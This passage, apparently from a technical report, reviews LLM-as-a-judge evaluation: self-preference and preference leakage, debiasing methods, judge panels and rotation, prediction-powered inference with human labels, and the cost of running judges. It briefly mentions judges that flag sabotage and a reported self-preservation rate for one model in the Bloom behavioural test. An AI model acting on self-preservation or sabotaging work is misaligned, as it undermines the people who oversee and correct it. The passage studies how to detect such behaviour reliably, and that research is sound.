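| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large leakage score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that models trained on their outputs had no distinctive style for either judge to favour.

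The team also varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote the data | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote the data | 2.8% |

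The preference was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so an evaluator may choose a judge from another company without knowing that a tested model learned from that judge's output.

The training method also mattered. When the students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, rather than from its own answers, the score was only 5.2%. When their prompts merely included a few of the teacher's answers, it was −2.7%.

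Recognition doesn't explain these results well, because the judges did no better than guessing at identifying their students' answers. A small classifier, however, could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the students had evidently picked up a style that the judges responded to but couldn't identify. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

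### Attachment to a name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on how models respond to their own names. In one task, a model matched its name and a rival's with positive and negative words. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over Claude's in 90% of its choices. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, the figure was 51%, about the same as chance.

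The likely reason is that GPT-4o had no information from the programming interface about which model it was. When the team added an instruction that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to 91%, and when the instruction falsely named it as Claude, the figure fell to 0.4%. Product ratings also shifted, but by less. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of a GPT-powered medical chatbot at 4.77 on a seven-point scale and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one at 5.12.

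None of these experiments involved marking answers, and judges usually see answers without names. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names in medical judging, self-preference fell slightly. A judge may not identify its own name correctly, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both readily accepted that they were versions of Claude. Some models may also overcorrect. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which real names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in small ones.

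False labels have also had mixed effects. Panickssery and colleagues tested them on two sets of news articles. On one set, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was wrong. There was no clear effect on the other set or with Llama 2. Hiding names is therefore a sensible precaution, but it can't be the main remedy because the bias also appears when answers are anonymous.

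### Disguising the author

If a judge favours familiar wording, changing the wording should reduce this bias. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The table shows how often four of the judges chose the right answer when their own was wrong.

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
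|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

All four improved, but three still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The change can also make a judge reject its own answer when it is right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest.

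Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-preference went up, and the judges became better at identifying which answer was originally theirs. The main remaining difference was the content, and the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

So these recognition tests partly measure agreement. A judge can identify its own answer by looking for the conclusion it would have reached, without recognising the writing. This weakens the 0.63 correlation as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, because a single mistaken belief could lead the judge both to identify an answer as its own and to prefer it. It also limits how much it helps to disguise answers by rewording them, since the judge will still choose the answer it believes is correct, as it must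 to be useful.

Style still has some influence. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the team paired it with an explanation they had written themselves.

Paraphrasing also failed in a small test by Li and colleagues, which used human-labelled pairs containing answers from models related to GPT-4 by training. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned before voting. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

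### Five verdicts instead of one

A familiar style may influence a judge's whole impression of an answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to limit this by changing the prompt. The judge compares two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of these comparisons wins overall.

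To measure the effect, they looked for answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. A judge's bias is then

One measure of a judge's self-preference is how often it picks its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when neither answer is its own.

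The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

The team tried the five-part verdict on four of the models that favoured themselves, and the models' bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of the drop came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three models' bias fell by less than a fifth on average.

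The measure may also count a general preference, such as one for long answers, as self-preference, although Yang and colleagues say the subtraction removes such preferences. In the baseline pairs, which are written by other models, each answer is treated in turn as the designated one, so a preference for length cancels out. If the judge's own answers are long, that preference still adds to its votes for itself, and subtracting the baseline doesn't remove it. It is also uncertain which answers are equal in quality, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.658 and any error they share affects the matching.

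### Pulling judges towards a consensus

UDA, short for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, adjusts the ratings that result from a judge's verdicts. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. After a comparison between models *i* and *j*, the rating of *i* changes by

*K*(*r* − *p*), where *p* = σ(*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*).

Here *r* is 1 if *i* wins and 0 if it loses, *p* is *i*'s chance of winning, predicted from the current ratings, and *K* controls the size of the change. If two models have equal ratings and *K* is 32, the winner gains 16 points.

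UDA uses a small neural network to set *K* and adjust *r* for each comparison. The network's inputs are how similar the two answers are to each other and how similar each is to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. In an invented example, if the winner is very similar to the judge's answer, the network might lower *K* to 10 and *r* to 0.7, so that the winner gains only 2 points. The network learns these adjustments without human labels, by bringing the ratings from ten judges closer to their average.

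Zhang and colleagues tested the trained network on 100 new prompts with human labels. The adjustment raised the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones from 0.65 to 0.81. Before it, the most self-favouring judge rated its own answers 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the largest excess for any judge was 4%.

But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so UDA is most useful to someone who can afford only one judge for each new test. Even then, someone must first run many judges to train the network. All these correlations are imprecise because the judges rated only ten models.

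The team also trained a version without the judge's own answers as input. The judges then agreed with each other even more closely, which was the training target, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no adjustment at all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA can also reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

### Panels and rotation

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias towards its own models and cost less than a seventh as much.

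A panel of judges dilutes favouritism. If one of five judges adds ten points to its own family's win rate, the panel's average rises by only two points. If every tested model has one judge from its family on the panel and all the judges are equally biased, the advantages cancel out. A model with no judge from its family is still at a disadvantage.

But five judges need five times as many calls as one to mark the same answers. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each answer to just one judge. The evaluator shuffles the questions, then gives the first answer to judge 1, the next to judge 2, and so on, returning to judge 1 after the last judge. Each judge marks an equal share of every model's answers, so each model's average score reflects the whole panel's leanings.

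To see why this works, take one tested model. Let σ_β² be the variance between its repeated answers to the same question, σ_γ² the variance between the judges' average marks for it, and σ_ε² the remaining noise. If there are *K* judges, *n* questions and *B* judge calls per question, these sources contribute the following variance to the model's average score:

- All judges mark each answer: (*K*σ_β² + σ_ε²)/(*nB*)
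- A random judge marks each answer: (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²)/(*nB*)
- The judges rotate: (σ_β² + σ_ε²)/(*nB*)

Rotation is better than the full panel because the same number of calls covers more answers. It is better than random assignment because each judge marks an equal share, which cancels the average differences between judges. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the three variances were 0.266, 0.947 and 1.486. With five judges, these give numerators of 2.82 for the full panel, 2.70 for random assignment and 1.75 for rotation.

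Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and judge all the answers. They then repeatedly sampled five judge calls per question and compared the resulting rankings with the full panel's ranking on all the data.

| Method | Rank correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 0.716 | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | 0.955 | 33% |
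| All five judges on each answer | 0.969 | 27% |
| Rotating judges | 0.980 | 20% |

On MindEval, a test of mental health support, using a single judge changed the winner 20% of the time, while the other three methods never did. Most of the benefit on this test came from using several judges, and how they were assigned hardly mattered.

These results show how cheaply rotation can reproduce the panel's ranking, but not whether that ranking is correct. Like any panel, rotation dilutes self-preference but doesn't remove it. It gives a fair average, but because only one judge marks each answer, nothing corrects that judge's bias or error in an individual verdict, such as whether a particular Bloom transcript shows sabotage.

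### Errors that all the judges share

As the ratings of answers in Indian languages showed, averaging several judges can't remove the errors they share. Suppose each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of *K* judges then has a variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*].

If ρ is 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, while two independent judges would reduce it to 50%. Adding more judges with the same ρ can't reduce it below 50%.

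Choosing judges from different families is meant to keep this correlation low. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so a panel of the strongest models may be less varied than its mix of developers suggests. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) proposes reserving one model family for judging and never testing its models, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias. Preference leakage is also a risk, because a tested model may have learned from the reserved family's output.

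Judges from different model families can share an error. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 marked the diagnoses that ten models made from 300 patient records. The three judges agreed so closely that using the median of their marks instead of the mean offered no clear advantage, but they were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. Rotating the judges or pulling their marks towards the consensus would not have corrected this strictness. The researchers found it by comparing the judges' marks with 300 scores from the expert panels, then used those scores to calibrate the judges.

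## How many human labels can a judge save?

A small set of human labels can correct a judge's average error, as in the study of hospital diagnoses. The judge marks everything, people mark a small random sample, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample. The judge is worth using only if the evaluator then needs fewer human labels than without it.

### Correcting a judge with a few gold labels

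The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a judge marks *N* answers as right (1) or wrong (0), and both the judge and people mark another *n*. If *j* is the judge's verdict on an answer and *g* is the gold label, the corrected score is

(1/*N*) Σ *j* − (1/*n*) Σ (*j* − *g*).

The first sum covers the answers that only the judge marked and gives the raw judge score. The second covers the answers with gold labels and gives the judge's estimated bias.

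In an invented example, a judge passes 4,000 of a model's 5,000 answers, so the raw score is 80%. People and the judge both mark another 200:

| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: right | 138 | 6 | 144 |
| People: wrong | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

The judge passed 82% of these answers and people passed 72%, so the estimated bias is 10 points and the corrected score is 80 − 10 = 70%. This is lower than the 72% from the human labels alone because the judge passed slightly more of these 200 answers than of the other 5,000, which suggests that the sample happened to be a little better than the rest.

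A noisy judge can make this adjustment too large. A refinement called PPI++ therefore scales it by a number λ:

(average gold label) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 5,000 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The best value here is about 0.65, which gives 72 + 0.65 × (80 − 82) = 70.7%.

| Method | Score | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of gold labels |
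|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 80% | 0.6 | – |
| 200 gold labels alone | 72% | 3.2 | 200 |
| Corrected score, λ = 1 | 70% | 2.8 | 258 |
| Corrected score, λ = 0.65 | 70.7% | 2.6 | 294 |

The raw score looks the most precise, but its standard error doesn't include the judge's bias, so collecting more verdicts would shrink the standard error without reducing the bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for numeric scores, tests on raw verdicts are most likely to produce false findings when the judge's agreement with people is "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when there is little noise.

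### High agreement can still give the wrong order

The judge in the example agrees with people on 84% of answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that this level of agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with the gold labels on a share *r* of answers, it is wrong on 1 − *r*. In the worst case, all its errors on one model's answers favour that model, and all its errors on the other's count against it. The measured gap between the models then shifts by 2(1 − *r*), or 30 points at 85% agreement. If model A is right 75% of the time and model B 50%, such a judge could give A 60% and B 65%. To guarantee the right order for two models that are two points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

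Errors that affect all models alike do much less harm. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that had the correct answer to only 60% of the questions in MMLU and a random wrong answer to the rest. It still ranked the models almost perfectly. Real judges' errors do more harm because they depend on which model wrote the answer, as the studies of family preference and shared mistakes found.

A judge that is weaker than every model it marks can reverse their order. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge's own answers, 80 of them right, serve as the key. Two models answer those 80 correctly, plus some of the other 20. The key is wrong on those 20, so the model that gets more of them right scores lower.

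| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 95 |
| Right answers where the judge is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 15 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 95 | 85 |

On the 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, a model loses a point for every right answer. The reversal is complete only because the questions have two options and both models correctly answer every question that the judge does. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's MMLU answers, 79% of which were correct, to mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The resulting order was badly wrong but not fully reversed.

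Gold labels for each model's answers solve this problem by measuring the judge's bias separately for each model. With enough labels, the corrected scores will put the models in the right order.

### What one judge is worth in labels

The *sample efficiency factor* is the number of gold labels needed without the judge divided by the number needed with it to get an equally precise estimate. In the worked example, it is 294/200, or about 1.5.

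It depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. With *n* gold labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, the variance of the corrected score is

[Var(*g*) − 2λ Cov(*g*, *j*) + λ² Var(*j*)] / *n*.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*g*, *j*)/Var(*j*), which gives Var(*g*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*. The variance from gold labels alone is Var(*g*)/*n*. Dividing the second by the first gives

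sample efficiency factor = 1/(1 − ρ²).

When ρ² is one third, as in the example, each gold label is worth 1.5. It is worth 2 when ρ² is 0.5, and 10 when ρ² is 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong verdicts on a random sample, no other unbiased method can give a more precise estimate from the same data.

A judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to ρ. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the gold labels 82% of the time and its average score matches the model's true accuracy, but ρ is zero, so it saves no human labels.

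### Why the limit is about two

The main theorem in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* is that a judge can at most double the value of the gold labels if it agrees with them at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. On yes-or-no questions, this limit applies to every judge that is no more accurate than the model it marks.

This is because a strong model makes few mistakes, and the judge makes at least as many. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge misjudges 10 of the 100, then at best the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Half of the answers it fails are then right, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8.

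The general proof works with the uncertainty that remains after the judge has given its verdict. Let *b* be the share of answers that the tested model gets right, and *c* the chance that an answer is right given the verdict on it. The remaining variance of the gold label is *c*(1 − *c*), which averages (1 − ρ²)*b*(1 − *b*). Someone who guessed the gold label at random with those odds would be wrong with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*). If *e* is the average of that error rate, then

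1 − ρ² = *e* / [2*b*(1 − *b*)].

Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge's agreement is no higher than *b*, *e* is at least 1 − *b*. So 1 − ρ² is at least 1/(2*b*), and the factor is at most 2*b*, which can't exceed 2.

The ceiling rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it marks. It is 4 for a judge that makes half as many mistakes and 20 for one that makes a tenth as many, though a real judge may fall well short of either. A given judge therefore tends to save fewer labels as the models it marks improve.

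The condition compares two percentages, not two models' abilities, so it also matters for tests of rare behaviour such as Bloom. If a model shows a behaviour in 2% of transcripts and the judge is wrong about 3% of them, the judge can at most double the value of human labels, however capable it is. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate for self-preservation was 10%. If that is accurate, a judge would have to agree with people on more than 90% of the model's transcripts before it could more than double the value of their labels.

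### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models. On MMLU, where they used the judge's answers as the answer key, the factor stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's factor came close to two for some of the six tested models but never reached it. The team dropped all ties, which cause much of the disagreement between judges and people, so the saving on the full benchmark may be smaller.

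Using the judge's confidence instead of a right-or-wrong verdict helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that each MMLU answer was right, its factor rose slightly above two for judging Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. For Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, the factor remained below two.

More recent judges can save even less when the gold labels are individual people's preferences. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The judges' published error rates imply that they would reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of only about 1.02 to 1.28. These figures are rough because the two error rates for each judge and pair of models come from a total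 of only 40 to 50 votes. Each vote also partly reflects one person's taste, which no judge can predict.

The correction was still necessary. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the 90% intervals from raw verdicts missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the usual formula, intervals from the human votes alone would have been about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have saved no human labels at this sample size.

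One reason is that the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels, which adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed labels, PPI++ beats gold labels alone only above a certain correlation or sample size, and always does worse if the correlation is zero. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. None of the six combinations reaches 0.4, and only GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro is above 0.2.

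### Reference answers, tools and easier checks

The limit of two assumes that marking an answer is about as hard as producing it. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could save more labels where marking is much easier, but they don't test this. Kappas from earlier experiments allow a rough test. If a judge and the gold labels choose each of two options about equally often, kappa is close to ρ, so the factor is about 1/(1 − κ²).

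| Judge | Task | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hard maths, reasoning and finance questions, no reference | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | Same questions, its own reference answers | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | Same questions, human reference answers | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | JudgeBench, no reference | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | JudgeBench, no reference | 4.3 |

Human reference answers clearly raise the factor above the limit, to about 2.8 for GPT-4o even on questions it had answered wrongly itself. People have to write these references, but only once per question, so with sixteen models, 200 references cover 3,200 answers.

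On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6's factor exceeds two without reference answers because the model can solve most of the questions. The benchmark's answers come from models earlier than Opus 4.6, and the factor would probably be lower for answers from models as strong as Opus 4.6.

If a set of tests fully defines what a program should do, running them gives the gold label, so neither a person nor a judge has to mark the answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes tool-using judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks, and the number of human labels they save should depend on how much of the verdict those checks settle. For sycophancy or essay quality, there may be little to check, so these methods help much less with a test like Bloom.

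### Labels for every model

Prediction-powered inference needs separate gold labels for each tested model. Bloom's published results cover 64 pairings of model and behaviour, so at 200 labels per pairing, people would have to read 12,800 transcripts, two thirds of the total.

A different correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, could make do with one labelled set. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers that it fails:

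true score = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If both rates are the same for every model, the evaluator can measure them once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on two MMLU-Pro subjects, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

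| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Using the same error rates across models made the comparison worse than using raw scores. In biology, the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the models.

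PPI++ identified the right leader in biology but overestimated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. The method is unbiased over many random samples, but Fiedler used a single split between labelled and unlabelled questions, so an unusual sample may have caused the error. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before sharing any labels, which reduces the number of labels saved.

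*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The limit does not strictly apply when an evaluator already has reliable information about those rates, because the proof of the limit treats the judge as a black box. But if the evaluator is wrong about the rates, the bias can return.

### Choosing which answers people label

The limit also assumes that people label a random sample. An evaluator can do better by sending them more of the answers that the judge is likely to get wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, labelled answers that had a low chance of selection must count for more. If π is the chance that people label a given answer, the evaluator averages *j* + (*g* − *j*)/π for the labelled answers and *j* for the rest.

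*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that π, the probability that an answer gets a human label, should be proportional to the judge's root mean squared error on that kind of answer, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 80% of them right. The judge is wrong on 1% of the 900 easy ones and half of the 100 hard ones, and the evaluator can afford 200 human labels. The rule assigns 88 labels to the hard answers and 112 to the easy ones. The resulting estimate of the model's accuracy is about as precise as one from 700 random human labels without a judge. Spreading the 200 labels at random, with the same judge, would be equivalent to only about 400.

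They also work out how many answers to label at random if the judge is equally reliable on all of them. The best share is

√[(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × *M*/(*V* − *M*)],

where *M* is the judge's mean squared error and *V* is the variance of the gold labels. If a verdict costs a hundredth as much as a label and *M* is half of *V*, people should label 10% of the answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule.

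In practice, the evaluator has to predict where the judge will be wrong. On Chatbot Arena questions, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed only about 40% of the usual budget to reach the same precision. But the "expensive" labels in that test came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict them, so the result is little evidence about replacing people. On a question-answering test with human labels, using the judge still helped, but choosing which answers to label was only slightly better than picking them at random. The judge's stated uncertainty varied too little to identify its mistakes.

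Focusing on particular subjects may not help much either. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude model on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a factor below two in all 57 subjects. When the roles were reversed, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the evaluator check the result after every label and stop once it is precise enough. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. Neither figure shows a saving over human labels alone, because an ordinary 95% interval of that width takes fewer than 400 human votes and no judge if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance. The freedom to stop at any time therefore seems to require more extra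 labels here than the judge saves.

Evaluators can also choose which items to label for other purposes. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, measures how well a judge agrees with people, and its selection methods make that measurement up to 41% more precise than random sampling does. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) picks the questions that best reveal which model is strongest, which may take fewer labels than estimating every model's score.

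Choosing comparisons carefully can't make up for failing to correct the judge's bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used 120 comparisons by a Llama judge to try to find the top models in a ranking. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share of top models found from 0.50 to only 0.51. Correcting the judge's bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

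## What does it cost to run a frontier model in both roles?

A judge that replaces few human labels can still be worth using if its verdicts are cheap. A verdict from a frontier model usually costs cents, but a large test needs thousands of verdicts, and small models are available for as little as an eightieth of the price.

### A formula for the bill

The evaluator pays to write each question once. Marking then requires a verdict on that question for every tested model, every order of presentation and every judge:

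total = *Q* × *w* + *Q* × *M* × *R* × Σⱼ (*a* × *xⱼ* + *b* × *yⱼ*)

Here *Q* is the number of questions, *w* the cost of writing one, *M* the number of tested models and *R* the number of orders. Each verdict uses *a* input tokens and *b* output tokens, for which judge *j*'s developer charges *xⱼ* and *yⱼ*. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, has a similar formula for marking, with an extra factor for repeating failed calls. The evaluator also pays for the tested models' answers, whichever judge marks them.

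These are list prices per million tokens in late 2026, from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 |
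| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Suppose 20 models answer 500 questions, and a judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer in both orders. That makes 500 × 20 × 2 = 20,000 verdicts. If each verdict takes 3,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, Fable 5.2 costs 2.4 cents for input and 4 cents for output per verdict, or $1,280 for all 20,000. Haiku 5.5 costs $16 for the same number.

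Now suppose the tested models are agents, and the judge reads a 200,000-token transcript of each task once. The judge gives only 10,000 verdicts, but they require two billion input tokens. The panel in the table consists of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 comparisons | $16 | $1,280 | $3,200 |
| 10,000 agent transcripts | $1,025 | $16,400 | $41,000 |

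Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku for the comparisons but only 16 times as much for the transcripts, because Haiku's price rises fivefold for long prompts. Rotating the three judges, as in CyclicJudge, would cut the panel's cost to a third, about $1,070 for the comparisons. GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku on short prompts, so a panel of those two small models and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could together make all 20,000 comparisons for $100.

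### Why the generator's price matters less

FLAME's questions cost about 28 cents each to write, so 500 would cost about $140. FLAME mainly used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write them, at list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Fable's prices are at most four times as high, so writing 500 questions with Fable would cost no more than about $560 if it used the same number of tokens. That is still less than half the cost of using Fable to mark the comparisons. YourBench cost far less, at under $2 a subject.

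Writing a question costs 28 cents. That is more than marking the answers with Fable if the evaluator tests only one or two models, and nearly nine times as much as marking them with Haiku even if the evaluator tests 20. But a cheaper generator can save at most 28 cents a question, and each bad question wastes expert time. FLAME's experts spent about 24 minutes on each question they inspected, which comes to $20 at an assumed $50 an hour. If experts check every question, even a free generator would lose its advantage once they had to reject about 1.4 percentage points more of its questions.

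Bloom is a partial exception because its evaluator also plays the user in each conversation, and the cost of this rises with the number of models tested.

### What moves the bill

Reasoning can raise the bill most. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the evaluator pays for that text even if they never see it. Google states that its output price includes these "thinking tokens". If Fable used 5,000 of them per verdict on top of the 1,000 output tokens assumed above, the 20,000 comparisons would cost $5,280 instead of $1,280.

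Token prices can be a misleading guide to what a judge costs. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of judges that work with very long videos, 17 judges each marked 630 pairs for a total of $340. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $82.21, about nine times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ($9.11), although its token prices are only five to seven times as high. The totals fit Google's batch prices if Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about three times as many output tokens as Flash-Lite. Running a small model on rented hardware wasn't always cheaper. Qwen 3.5 9B cost $24.61 in computing time, more than the $21.44 that Google charged for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

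Short verdicts keep costs down. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) used three open Qwen models to produce 211,386 verdicts for about $288. The models read about 7,600 tokens per verdict and wrote about 59. At Fable's list price, the same tokens would have cost about $13,300.

The cost of averaging several scores rises more slowly than the number of scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 pick the best of four answers by scoring each one. Using eight scores per answer instead of one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and cost only five times as much, because OpenAI charged for the input once. Much of the gain may come from breaking ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%. Three scores gave most of the benefit. Adding one sentence about what to look for raised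 accuracy by three points at almost no cost.

Two discounts reduce the price without changing the judge:

- *Batch processing.* Anthropic and Google charge half price for requests that can wait. This suits most marking, and cuts Fable's bill for the comparisons to $640.
- *Caching.* The developer stores text that the judge has already read and charges less when it appears again. Suppose Fable marks one 200,000-token transcript on ten criteria in separate calls. Without caching, this costs $16.40. With caching, the first reading costs $2.00 and each later one 4 cents, so the total is $2.76 including the verdicts. Caching does little for a transcript that the judge reads only once.

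Evaluators can also ask fewer questions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article that collects published evaluation costs, cites research in which cutting computing 100- to 200-fold on a large set of conventional tests kept the ranking nearly the same. For agents, the best reported reduction was only 2- to 3.5-fold. Cutting 500 questions to 100 would lower Fable's bill for the comparisons to $256 but make the standard errors 2.2 times as large, so the shorter test would suit a first round better than a comparison of closely matched models.

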